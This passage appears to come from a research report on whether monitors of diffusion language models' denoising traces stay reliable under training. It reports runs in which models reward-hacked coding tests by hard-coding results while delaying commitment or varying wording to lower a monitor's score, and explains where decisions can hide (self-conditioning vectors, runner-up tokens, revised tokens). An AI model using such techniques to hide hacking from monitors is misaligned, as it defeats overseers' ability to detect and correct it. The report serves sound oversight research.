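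Part of this could come from the way the score compares programs. It counts two hard-coded programs with different variable names as different, so a model could lower its score by varying the wording of the same hack. Zhou and Tao recommend comparing programs by running them, but they did not do this. They did rule out the 64-token limit on the sampled programs as an artefact, because the final programs in these runs had a median length of 11 to 18 tokens and the limit rarely prevented a match.

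The delay also explains only part of the five-cut run with seed 2, where 86 of the 113 hacks were not hard-coded test results and Zhou and Tao could not say what those 86 were.

### Why the probe's low score was a different failure

The probe's score during training was about one in a billion, yet all three probe runs ended in hacking. The score was already that low at the first training step, before the model could have learned anything, so this was not another case of a model learning to evade its monitor.

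The cause was the position at which the probe read the activations. In the test before training, it read them at the end of the program. During training, the software first appended a fixed exchange in which a user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes, and the probe read the activations at the last token of that exchange. There it gave almost the same score to every output, so it added practically nothing to the reward or the loss. When Zhou and Tao later applied the probe to the same runs at the end of the program, the average scores were between 0.58 and 0.68.

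In the study by Wong and colleagues, by contrast, the probe gave useful scores at first, but training made them less useful. Zhou and Tao's probe runs don't show how a working probe would have performed, but they do show that a monitor that does well before training may not work during training if it reads a different position.

### What made delay easy

Zhou and Tao point to several features of their set-up that favoured this outcome. The penalty is purely relative, so it always pushes towards later commitment rather than towards a particular level. A group in which every output commits equally early receives no penalty. For the same reason, a developer could not have detected hacking from the logged penalties, which averaged between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run with a commitment penalty, whether or not the model was hacking.

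The minimum length for the reasoning gave the model room to delay commitment. The experiment needed some such rule because a model can also escape the measurement by not reasoning at all. In one of Wang and colleagues' coding tests, a small model learned to skip its reasoning, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut.

The training also used a KL coefficient β of only 0.0001, which did little to keep the model near its starting point. Zhou and Tao took the environment from Taufeeque and colleagues, whose earlier experiments produced honest behaviour when both β and the monitor's penalty were high enough. A commitment penalty might do better under those conditions.

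Three runs per monitor are enough to show that a score of zero can occur with either kind of behaviour, but too few to estimate how often each occurs or whether five cuts work better than one. An earlier single-cut run with seed 0 collapsed into producing programs that never passed the visible test, and Zhou and Tao replaced it with the run in the table.

### The same score for denoising steps

A diffusion model offers a natural place to cut, because every denoising step leaves a canvas. An auditor can freeze the canvas x^(t) of a run that ended in the text y, let the sampler finish it N times with fresh random draws, and count how many of the new texts y_{t,n} match y:

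c(t) = (1/N) · Σ(n = 1 … N) Eq(y_{t,n}, y)

A weighted average of c(t) over the steps then serves as ψ. No published experiment appears to have trained a diffusion model against this score, so any claim about how reliable it would remain under such training is inferred from its definition and from related measurements.

In the closest of these, *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) completed each of LLaDA's partly filled canvases many times to estimate how likely it was to end in a text that met a given constraint. They wanted to find out when the sampler could drop classifier-free guidance, an extra calculation that steers the text towards the prompt. For prompts that needed guidance only early on, dropping it at the estimated point kept the success rate within a preset margin of full guidance on all 13 types of task. Many tokens were still masked at that point.

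Late commitment is at least as easy for a diffusion model to display as it was for Llama, because the sampler only has to leave a position open, while Llama had to write filler. Without any training, the window rule that Yeom and colleagues tested made the two LLaDA models commit reasoning to 95% or 96% of a short canvas before committing the answer.

A model may have already settled on an answer while the answer position is still masked. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this with 150 multiple-choice questions on Dream and two LLaDA-type models. At step 20 of 32, they wrote a passage with the correct evidence into a reserved part of the canvas. Four steps later, they masked either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning, and let the model fill in the masked positions. Accuracy was 55.6% when the old reasoning stayed and 96.7% when the model had to rewrite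 it, which suggests that the old reasoning often preserved the old decision. The effect depends on the model and answer format, since it almost disappeared for Dream when the answers were free text.

In such a run, the commitment log would show that the answer was committed late. But the resampled score would be high as soon as the reasoning determined the answer, so it can be used to detect an early decision that is not visible in the commitment order.

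### Could a diffusion model lower the resampled score by delaying?

Llama could answer differently when interrupted because the method gave it a visible cue by closing the reasoning early and opening a code block. Resampling a canvas adds no such cue, because the sampler continues running and produces the new completions by the same process as the original text.

This limits what a delay can achieve. Let p_k(t) be the probability that a run continuing from x^(t) ends in outcome k. The original text and a resampled one are two independent continuations of the same canvas, so their expected agreement is

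E[c(t)] = Σ_k p_k(t)²

Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of an outcome is a martingale, meaning its average over all possible next steps equals its current value. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so expected agreement cannot fall from one step to the next and never falls below its value on the empty canvas.

Suppose a model hacks 94% of the time, and Eq counts two programs as equal whenever both are hacks or neither is. Average agreement is then at least 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.89 at every step, whatever order the model commits its tokens in, so committing the copied values late would not bring it to zero.

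If Eq compares texts exactly, as it did for Llama, the model could still lower the score by varying its wording. If it spread its hacks evenly over 20 spellings, agreement could start at about 0.04. An auditor who saves time by filling all open positions in a single pass would also lose the guarantee, because the completions would no longer come from the ordinary process.

A high score is also common in honest runs. In tests of LLaDA on multiple-choice questions, *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that the correct answer often became the top candidate well before decoding ended. If the sampler is deterministic, as in many experiments with LLaDA, every completion is identical and c(t) is 1 from the first step. A penalty on the score would then be the same for every run. With some randomness, it could penalise a model for being sure of a correct answer.

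### Revision and cost

Revision changes what a commitment means. When a sampler never undoes a commitment, *HiLo-RD* (2026) notes, the set F_t of texts it can still reach only shrinks:

F_{t+1} ⊆ F_t

If a sampler can reopen positions, a model could commit a harmless token early and replace it near the end, and the commitment order would not show the replacement. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids this by defining commitment as the earliest step after which a prediction no longer changes.

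The resampled score doesn't depend on which tokens are visible. In the earlier example about the number 91, the canvas at step 2 still shows "Yes", but the network already gives "No" a probability of 0.95. Most completions from that canvas would probably end in "No", so c(2) would be high for the final answer even though the visible answer was still "Yes". The calculation with p_k also remains valid when tokens are revised, provided the frozen state contains everything the next step uses. For DiffusionGemma, that includes both the canvas and the self-conditioning vectors.

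Resampling would require the equivalent of ten further full runs for every training output, with cuts at the same five fractions of the denoising steps and four completions at each. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* when they included completions from intermediate canvases in LLaDA's reward, so they generated only one extra completion per output, from a randomly chosen step.

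Their reward would also conflict with a penalty on early commitment. It increases when completions from the intermediate canvas are correct more often than completions from an empty one, so it favours canvases that already make the correct answer likely. A developer who combined the two would reward and penalise some of the same correct runs for the same progress.

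## Where a decision can sit without appearing in the commitment order

A decision can sit in several places that the commitment order doesn't show: the activations inside a pass, the self-conditioning vectors, tokens that rank second or third at a position, and tokens that the sampler accepts and later replaces. A decision can also be hidden in a large batch of tokens that commit together.

### Opaque serial depth

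Activations are hard to read, but a model can carry out only a limited number of successive steps with them in a single pass. All these models are transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed number of layers. An autoregressive model can bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it in the next pass, so a calculation with too many successive steps for one pass has to go through text.

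Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. They treat a whole generation as a circuit of simple operations that take at most two numbers each, and mark the points whose contents people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no marked point on the way. Operations that can run in parallel do not add to it, so summing eight numbers in three rounds of pairwise addition adds 3 to the depth rather than 7. For a transformer with L layers, activations of width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L · (log T + log D).

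A diffusion model feeds the output of each pass into the next. If people can read what passes between the steps, the longest opaque path covers one step. Otherwise it runs through all of them. Engels and colleagues calculated both cases for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | States between steps | Depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | – | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
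| DiffusionGemma, 48 steps | Unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum number of steps. A typical run takes 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to between a quarter and a third of its value, or roughly seven to ten times Gemma 4's depth. All three numbers come from an automatic calculator and are loose upper bounds. For models of this type, the calculator counts a sorting operation that is there only for efficiency, which probably explains why the larger Gemma 4 31B gets a depth of just 13,750.

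The opaque path also ends with each canvas, so it cannot carry unreadable states into the next one. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model creates the context for the next canvas by running the finished canvas's tokens through the network again, and it starts that canvas with its self-conditioning vectors at zero.

LLaDA and Dream are more restricted because they carry only the canvas from one pass to the next. Any prediction the sampler does not commit is lost, and the next pass must recompute it from the committed tokens. Any computation too long for one pass must go through those tokens, and a log that stores them will record it. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable snapshot is not an explanation. A chain of thought often sets out its reasoning because it imitates human writing, and a half-filled canvas may have no such structure.

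Researchers disagree about how to classify DiffusionGemma. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A state counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce material that humans can understand there, the developer has not added new kinds of output, and no later training directly turns the tokens into a code for something else. By this rule, LLaDA and Dream have low opaque serial depth, while DiffusionGemma has high depth because it also passes on vectors that have no counterpart in ordinary text.

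Neither approach settles what happens when a model is trained against a monitor. Sheffield and colleagues' rule deliberately ignores the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it would still assign LLaDA a low depth even if training made its traces illegible. The figure of 1.1 depends on measurements of one released model, and further training could invalidate them.

### What the self-conditioning vectors carry

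After each step, DiffusionGemma calculates a vector for every position i:

s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) · e_v

Here p_i(v) is the temperature-adjusted probability of token v at that position, and e_v is the token's embedding, the vector the network uses to represent it. A small network transforms s_i, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas in the next step. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "No" has 0.45, the next pass receives a mixture of both, while the canvas shows at most one.

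A log of the full probabilities contains all the information in these vectors, because the model calculates the vectors from the probabilities alone, but the commitment order contains none of it. A full log is very large, so it matters in practice whether logging the probabilities of a few tokens per position is enough.

Engels and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what depends on it. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of a few tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.41, 0.02 and 0.02. With a threshold of 3%, the first two keep their values and the other 0.04 is divided among about 262,000 tokens, which erases almost all the information it could have carried.

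DiffusionGemma performed as well as before on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions when the vectors kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. Stricter limits generally lowered its scores.

A single token from this vocabulary can convey up to 18 bits, and an unordered set of eight can still convey about 129, without counting their probabilities. To test whether people could understand the tokens, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted a token as explained if it matched a token in the final response within ten positions of its own, or was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in embedding space.

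With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens met one of these criteria, even in the first steps. With the top-eight rule, many tokens met none of them, especially late in a run, when one token usually has almost all the probability and the other seven are close to noise. However, Engels and colleagues say they cannot rule out that such tokens carry reasoning.

The criteria are generous because they cover up to 21 positions with 51 tokens each, so about 1,070 tokens could count as explained at any one position. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so rare words are unlikely to match by chance, but common words and punctuation will match easily. A bigger limitation is that the percentages are averages over ordinary conversations. A decision to copy a test result might involve only a few positions, and an alternative the model considered and dropped would tend to fall among the unexplained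 tokens because it does not appear in the final text.

A later replication examined why stricter limits reduced performance. When the vectors kept only the top token, DiffusionGemma often began repeating one token and never reached an answer. The researchers then doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperature range to 1.0–0.5 and lowered the entropy bound from 0.1 to 0.02. The repetition largely stopped, and the model kept most of its performance with a single token per position.

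An earlier version of DiffusionGemma, before reinforcement learning, also produced repetition with only 48 steps, even though its vectors were intact. This supports the view that the loops come from fast sampling, so they don't show that the model needed the missing information. However, the gentler sampler also commits fewer tokens per step and gives the model more steps, so more information can pass through the canvas. At the default speed, the vectors may still carry some of that information.

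### When a runner-up decides the output

The same experimenters looked for tasks where the vectors did matter. In one, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally wrote G and J. At an intermediate step, the experimenters raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

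The model also responded to several added letters at once more often than chance would predict, which suggests that it can carry out the same small calculation on several candidates in parallel. But the effect was not significant on tasks that involved multiplication or absolute values. A fixed shift may be a special case. If the network represents it as a linear operation, applying it to a mixture of letters automatically produces a mixture of shifted letters.

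In the letter task, the experimenters themselves put the alternative into the vectors. They also found one case in which DiffusionGemma did something similar unaided. Asked for a word-level palindrome, it first had a sentence about falling leaves on the canvas, then switched to "All for one and one for all." The second sentence's probability had started near zero and risen over several steps while the canvas still showed the first. When the experimenters removed the second sentence's words from the distribution during those steps, the switch did not happen. A record of revisions would show the switch only once it had reached the canvas.

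Engels and colleagues call it sequence smearing when a model's predictions contain two or more candidate texts at once. In the question about square numbers between 400 and 800, the predictions at step 3 were a roughly equal mixture of a version with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a version with a one-digit answer. The one-digit version shifts all the following text by one position. By step 4 the predictions had settled on the one-digit version, with the incorrect answer 9.

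A milder form, token smearing, affects single words. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function for checking brackets, it spread the word "bracket" over a cluster of positions in the function's description before fixing the word's position. Engels and colleagues did not see this in a Collatz sequence, where the model could not predict far ahead because each number depends on the one before.

Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma used sequence smearing for spacing, but saw no convincing case of it involving two texts with clearly different meanings. The palindrome appears to be such a case, though a harmless one.

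Even a monitor with the runner-up tokens may struggle to reconstruct the alternatives, because the log gives separate probabilities for each position and does not record which runner-up tokens go together. If ten positions have two plausible tokens each, there are 1,024 combinations, most of which the model may never have been likely to produce. The two sentences in the palindrome example were easy to recognise, but a partly formed plan to tamper with a test could be much harder to pick out.

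### Tokens that disappear from the output

DiffusionGemma can also use a token on the canvas and then remove it. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, for example, the model has to write 13 as "1Gold" but still needs the value 13 to calculate 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning.

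DiffusionGemma sometimes succeeded, often by generating the 3 first, calculating the later terms and only then replacing the 3 with "Gold". In other runs, "Gold" rose to second or third place but never replaced the 3. Engels and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble undoing a prediction that gained high probability early.

As in the example about 91, the commitment order would mislead someone who reads it together with the finished text. If the sampler accepts the 3 before the next term, the model appears to have written "Gold" and somehow worked out the next term from it.

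A masked sampler that never reopens positions cannot do this, because the 3 would stay in the answer. But text committed earlier can still preserve a decision, as Liao and Li found when they masked an answer and left the old reasoning in place.

### Many tokens in one step

DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass on average. The sampler draws each of them without seeing the others, so if the tokens in a batch fit together, the network must have made them fit before the draw. The entropy bound gives a more exact limit. A batch's total entropy can be at most

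0.1 + H_max

where H_max is the entropy of its least certain token. If that token is split 70–30 between two options, the total is at most 0.71, which corresponds to about one bit. A batch of 20 tokens then contains roughly one open choice between two options, and the state at the start of the step already determined nearly everything else. The commit step is therefore only the latest time at which the network could have made the decision.

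Training can make these batches larger. DiffusionGemma's reinforcement learning stage also trained the model to finish in fewer steps, and tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. After the reward levelled off, further training still reduced the model's entropy and the number of steps. Fewer steps give a monitor less information about commitment order, but they also shorten the path of opaque computation.

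Sheffield and colleagues considered counting a state as readable only if each pass produces a small amount of text. They regard a sentence per pass as acceptable and 10,000 tokens as concerning. They left this condition out of their main definition, partly because they did not expect it to make much difference. They also note that a tight limit on text per pass could increase the incentive to pack hidden information into each token.

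### Answers that are readable before they are committed

Several studies have tried to read a model's answer before the sampler commits it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* tracked LLaDA-8B's most probable tokens on GSM8K and recorded when they first matched the correct answer. The table gives the share of runs with a match within the first quarter and the first half of the steps. In some runs, the text "Answer:" marked where the answer should go.

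| Commit rule | "Answer:" added | After 25% of steps | After 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |

Both the commit rule and the block size contribute to the differences between the first and last rows, since the first used blocks of 32 positions and the last a single block of 256. In some of the random-order runs, the sampler would already have committed the answer. But after a quarter of the steps it has filled only about a quarter of the positions, so in at least about 60% of these runs the correct answer was the top prediction at a position that was still open.

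These figures probably overstate how often LLaDA had settled on an answer, because they include only runs that ended correctly and the first match may have been temporary. A stronger test is to commit the model's early prediction. The same paper's sampler, Prophet, does this by filling every open position at once when the average gap between the scores of the two leading tokens in the answer region is large enough. Prophet doesn't use the correct answer, yet it cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy. *Just on Time* (2026) describes a similar method that fixes each token separately once its prediction looks stable.

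LLaDA passes no predictions between steps, so when its prediction at an open position stays the same, the network is recomputing it each time from the prompt and the committed tokens. Delaying the commitment would therefore not hide the answer from a monitor with access to the probabilities. To hide it, training would also have to change what the network predicts at that position or make the prediction less certain.

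Evidence from hidden states is weaker. In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde trained linear probes on LLaDA-8B's activations to predict whether its final answer to a GSM8K problem would be correct. The probes averaged 63.9% accuracy over the first half of the steps and reached 83.5% at the last step. The paper compares this with a chance level of 50%, but LLaDA answered only 39.7% of the problems correctly, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 60% unless the probe's test set was balanced. Probes trained to recover the numerical answer itself failed at every step.

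A failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing, because the network may represent it in a form the probe cannot use. The probes in this study also read an average over all positions, which could blur a number held at one of them. DiffusionGemma's activations look more accessible for other kinds of information. In the follow-up experiments, probes trained on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts, such as clickbait, also largely worked on DiffusionGemma. But Engels and colleagues had trouble using a method that worked between steps to turn activations from its middle layers into words.

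### Would training move decisions into these places?

The measurements on DiffusionGemma give some reason for optimism. Google DeepMind had already trained the released model with rewards for correct mathematics and code, and its vectors still consisted mostly of recognisable guesses. The architecture also helps, because each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, and training cannot change that while the formula stays the same. Hard problems also seem to make the model reason on the canvas, since it usually settled their answers only after the reasoning was in place.

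Even so, the tokens could lose their ordinary meanings. A model could learn to treat a 4% probability of "tangerine" at some position as a sign that it should hard-code the answer. The vector would still be a mixture of words, and the ablation would still preserve it, but a person reading it would learn nothing. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive outcome-based reinforcement learning could make the states between steps much more opaque.

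Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that people can read a model's text because training on human writing gives the model an incentive to use words as people do. Other incentives weaken this one, most of all those that directly oppose it. A penalty from a trajectory monitor could directly oppose it if the model would otherwise openly state what the monitor is meant to detect.

The training method also matters. If a developer lets gradients flow from later denoising steps back through the self-conditioning vectors, training directly optimises what the vectors carry. Sheffield and colleagues consider this an especially likely way to make a state unreadable. A policy gradient that treats each step's inputs as fixed optimises the vectors' contents less directly, but Wong and colleagues saw activations drift away from a probe even though the probe affected training only through the reward.

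Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that interpretability methods can fully replace readable reasoning, and they expect these methods to become less effective as models grow. They predict that even token-only diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, particularly after heavy reinforcement learning, because diffusion models work on the whole text at once. The paper includes no experiments that test these forecasts.

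Limited depth offers little protection when the unwanted behaviour is easy. A model that copies an expected result from its prompt needs no long calculation and can commit the result late. The copied value would probably still be visible among the top predictions to a monitor with access to the probabilities. If the developer also trained against that monitor, the training would reward the model for keeping the value out of its early predictions or representing it in a way that people cannot read.

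## How to test whether training has made a denoising trace misleading

To find out whether training makes a denoising trace misleading, researchers would have to train a diffusion model against a trajectory monitor and then measure its behaviour in some other way. Five searches of arXiv found no such experiment, but they did not cover research forums, company reports or news, so less formal work may exist. The nearest proposal, from Engels and colleagues, is to make DiffusionGemma hide its reasoning from the final answer. This would create a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a dangerous property so they can study it. They also suggest a second, with a chain of thought that is harder to monitor.

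Researchers can check whether a test for staged traces works by running it on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to stage its traces. For instance, they could fine-tune LLaDA on hard-coded programs, rearranged so that the copied values commit last. If the test misses this staging, its negative results on other models can't be trusted. Finding out whether ordinary training against a monitor produces staging requires a controlled experiment instead, which can reuse most of its methods from work on other models.

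### The model, the task and the monitor

LLaDA-8B is a sensible first choice because its weights are open, it passes only the canvas from step to step, and most work on training the commitment order has used it. At least at first, the sampler should never reopen a position once it has committed a token there. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) derives a training method for masked models that assigns credit to each denoising step, but leaves models that revise their tokens to future work. Revision would change both the set of possible actions and the derivation.

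LLaDA often generates text in blocks, which fixes much of the order in advance. *Schedule-Calibrated Commitment Order in Blockwise Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that blocks can force a high correlation between commitment order and reading order even if the order inside each block is random or reversed. Suppose a sampler fills 256 positions one at a time in eight blocks of 32. About 12% of pairs of positions lie within one block, so a model that filled every block backwards would still have a K of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The experiment should therefore let the model fill any position from the start, or measure the order only within blocks. Dream is less suitable because its default settings produce an approximately left-to-right order, according to *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

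The task could be the Python problems that Zhou and Tao used, where only the visible test counts towards the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) separates reward from measurement in the same way, rewarding models for passing a leaky evaluator and using a strict one only for auditing. If every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the leaky one, the difference between the two pass rates is the share of programs that pass only through the loophole.

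Two checks come before any penalty. First, the model has to learn to hack when nobody monitors it, because otherwise it has nothing to hide. Zhou and Tao required a hack rate of at least 80% in their unmonitored run. Second, the monitor has to distinguish hacks from other programs. Zhou and Tao required an AUROC of at least 0.65.

A trajectory monitor could easily fail the second check. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* found that when LLaDA filled gaps in Wikipedia text, it settled on numbers earlier, on average, than on nouns, verbs or function words. A monitor that treats early numbers as a sign of copied test results might therefore flag many honest programs.

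### The arms of the experiment

Each arm trains the token predictor with the same algorithm and differs in the penalty, the commit rule or the loophole.

| Arm | What the penalty depends on | Commit rule |
|---|---|---|
| No loophole | No penalty | Fixed |
| No monitor | No penalty | Fixed |
| No monitor, trained rule | No penalty | Trained |
| Trace penalty | Denoising trace | Fixed |
| Trace penalty, trained rule | Denoising trace | Trained |
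| Output penalty | Finished program | Fixed |
| Random penalty | Shuffled trace scores | Fixed |

The arm without a loophole, which Wong and colleagues also used, shows how well the model can learn the task without cheating. In this arm, all the tests count towards the reward, so the final evaluation needs new ones.

In the two arms with a trained rule, a small network also learns which positions to commit, like the policy of Shibaev and colleagues but without remasking. One of these arms has no monitor because training the rule for accuracy alone can change the commitment order. Without that arm, an experimenter could mistake this change for an effect of the penalty.

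A variant that needs less compute would isolate staging even better. It would start with a model that already hacks, freeze its predictor and train only the commit rule against the monitor. If the monitor's score fell sharply while the model hacked as often as before, the new commit order would be the obvious explanation.

The output penalty uses a monitor that reads only the finished program, to test whether any loss of information is specific to penalties on the trace. Penalizing the output might also cause such a loss. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the output made the chain of thought less revealing, even on new tasks.

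For the random penalty, the experimenter scores the traces of all eight answers to a prompt and then shuffles the scores among the answers. The penalties keep their size and spread but no longer depend on which trace is suspicious. This control is needed because a noisy penalty can slow learning, so that hacking may start only after the experiment has ended. If hacking is as rare with shuffled scores as with real ones, the experiment gives no evidence that the monitor's judgments reduced it. Wong and colleagues included a similar control, a monitor that was right only half the time.

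Shuffling matches the size of the random penalty, at least until the arms begin to behave differently. The output penalty is harder to match because its monitor uses a different scale. Under GRPO, deducting 0.5 from all eight answers in a group has no effect, but deducting 1 from four of them can have a large effect, even though the average penalty is the same. The experimenter should therefore match the spread of the penalties within groups as well as their average size.

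### Three possible outcomes

Let d be the share of programs that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one, and h the share that pass all tests. If the monitor's score falls during training, there are three outcomes to distinguish:

- Behaviour improves: d falls, and h stays the same or rises.
- Behaviour persists under a benign trace: d stays about the same.
- Capability collapses: h falls because the model no longer writes working programs.

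In a collapse, d can also fall, so a collapsed run would look like a success if judged by the hacking rate alone. Wong and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it solved less than about half as many problems as the original model. The experimenter should set such thresholds before training, since many runs will fall between the clear cases.

Comparing the end of a run with its beginning also helps. In Zhou and Tao's three better runs, about 83% of the programs that passed the visible test early in training also passed the hidden tests. Late in training, the shares were 83%, 74% and 76%. The penalty may have kept the model from getting worse, but it did not raise this share above its early level.

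The following numbers are invented. Runs A and B both use a trace penalty.

| Measure | No monitor | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks (d) | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Passed all tests (h) | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| Failed the visible test | 8% | 45% | 8% |
| Average monitor score for hacks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Average monitor score for other programs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average monitor score overall | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

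The overall score is 0.56 lower in both penalised runs. If s_H is the average score for hacks and s_N the average for all other programs, the overall score is

s = d · s_H + (1 − d) · s_N

Run A has a low score because d fell from 80% to 10%, and its monitor still detects the remaining hacks. In run B, d did not change, but s_H fell from 0.90 to 0.20. A developer who logs only s cannot tell the two runs apart. To split s into its parts, the developer has to use the hidden tests to identify which programs are hacks.

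The hidden tests can miss hacks because, as Zhou and Tao acknowledge, a program that hard-codes enough cases can pass every available test without solving the problem. Generating new test inputs after training ends makes this kind of hack harder. But even perfect tests would show only that run B hacks, not how its traces came to look harmless or when the model settled on the hack. The remaining diagnostics address those questions.

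### Resampling from a frozen canvas

Engels and colleagues suggest restarting the sampler from intermediate denoising steps to find out when a model has settled the structure of its answer. To look for staging, an experimenter could resample runs that ended in a hack, as for the commitment-curve score. Instead of matching texts, they would run the hidden tests on the completions. They could then calculate the share of completions from each saved canvas that are hacks, and compare this curve with the step at which the copied value committed.

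Suppose the model hacks a problem 40% of the time when it starts from an empty canvas. After a quarter of the steps, the canvas contains only a loop and some variable names, but 95% of completions from that point are hacks. The model doesn't commit the copied value until near the end, so the trace makes the decision to hack appear to happen much later than it did.

This test works only on problems that the model sometimes solves honestly. If the model hacks a problem 98% of the time from an empty canvas, the prompt and weights have largely determined the outcome before the first token appears, so the curve is nearly flat and cannot show when the model committed to hacking. In a run where the model hacks almost every time, few usable problems may be left.

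Resampling also does not identify which text on the canvas determines the decision. Liao and Li tested this by taking the reasoning a diffusion model had written in one run, putting it into another run on the same question, masking the answer and letting the model finish. When the second run had correct evidence, its accuracy was 70.4% with reasoning written under correct evidence and 54.0% with reasoning written under false evidence. The reasoning from false evidence moved answers toward the one it supported by 28 points more than a shuffled copy of the same tokens did.

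The same operation could reveal whether a harmless-looking loop carries a plan to hack. An experimenter would copy the loop from a hacking run into an honest run on the same problem, mask everything else and count how often the result is a hack. A shuffled loop would again be the control, but an imperfect one, because shuffling makes the text less fluent as well as less meaningful.

A negative result from one model is not enough. In Liao and Li's free-text questions, reopening the reasoning along with the answer raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 54% in LLaDA but made almost no difference in Dream. Random sampling also matters. Their main experiments always used the most probable token, and the comparable effect for multiple-choice answers was 50 points on 150 questions. In a replication on 50 questions with ordinary random sampling, it was 14 points.

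### Forcing a different order

If a model has only rearranged its trace, it should still hack when the sampler imposes another order. For run B, the experimenter would reserve a position for the returned value and have the sampler commit it first. If the model still returns the copied value about 80% of the time, the late commitment was not needed for the hack. For the unmonitored model, the sampler would instead hold back the returned value until the rest of the function is in place. If hacking then becomes rarer, the order had influenced the behaviour. Yeom and colleagues delayed answer letters in this way.

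Forcing a model to commit tokens in an unfamiliar order can make its writing worse. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. In one setting, the perplexity of LLaDA's output rose from 9.5 with the usual confidence rule to 13.1 with a random order. It was 10.6 with a rule that favoured tokens that steer the text towards a chosen sentiment but also gave some weight to confidence.

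Committing an answer early can also make it less accurate. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* masked the final answer and some earlier digits in 2,000 arithmetic solutions. When the model was more uncertain about the earlier digits, its error rate on the final answer was 17 to 30 percentage points higher. An honest program could fail for the same reason if the model had to commit its returned value first.

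The test is more informative when the hack survives a forced order. If hacking disappears, the order may have mattered, or the model may have lost the ability to write any working program. Counting the programs that run without errors helps separate these explanations, as does a second forced order that raises perplexity by the same amount but leaves the returned value alone.

### Corrupting early commitments

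In a staged trace, the model commits a loop and some variable names early, but the returned value does not depend on them. An experimenter can replace these early tokens with fluent but wrong code, hold the replacements fixed and let the sampler finish. In an honest program, a wrong loop usually produces a wrong result or forces the model to rewrite the function around it. In run B, the copied value should stay the same, and the program should still pass the visible test unless the damaged loop crashes it. The corruption test on DiffusionGemma followed the same logic but used random tokens.

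The timing of the corruption affects what it can reveal. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* re-masked 20% of the tokens at different steps of a 32-step run and let LLaDA continue. Around the middle of the run, this lowered final accuracy by about 11 points, but 99.7% of the loss came from the re-masked positions. At step 2, the loss was 3.1 points, and nearly all of it came from other positions. To learn whether the returned value depends on the loop, the experimenter should therefore corrupt tokens early and measure the effect at other positions.

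A returned value that survives corruption does not prove that the loop was decoration, because many tokens can carry the same decision and damaging a few may change nothing. Liao and Li ranked the reasoning tokens by their influence on the answer and reopened the top three quarters, together with the answer. With correct evidence on the canvas, the models then answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% after reopening all of the reasoning. Some honest programs will also survive the damage, because the model can write a second, correct loop. A useful test compares hacks with honest solutions to the same problem, with the same amount of damage to each.

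### When a probe can read the answer

A trained probe may be able to read a decision from the hidden states before the sampler commits it. Let t_read be the first step from which the probe predicts the outcome reliably, and t_commit the step at which the decisive token commits. The delay is

g = t_commit − t_read

If g is much larger after training against the trace monitor and the hacking rate has not changed, the model has probably delayed the visible commitment without delaying the decision.

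A positive g is normal in models not trained against a monitor. In an example from *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, the model had settled on the answer "3" after half the steps, while the intermediate calculation "2/2 = 1" was still masked. Only a change in g relative to the arms without a monitor would be evidence of staging.

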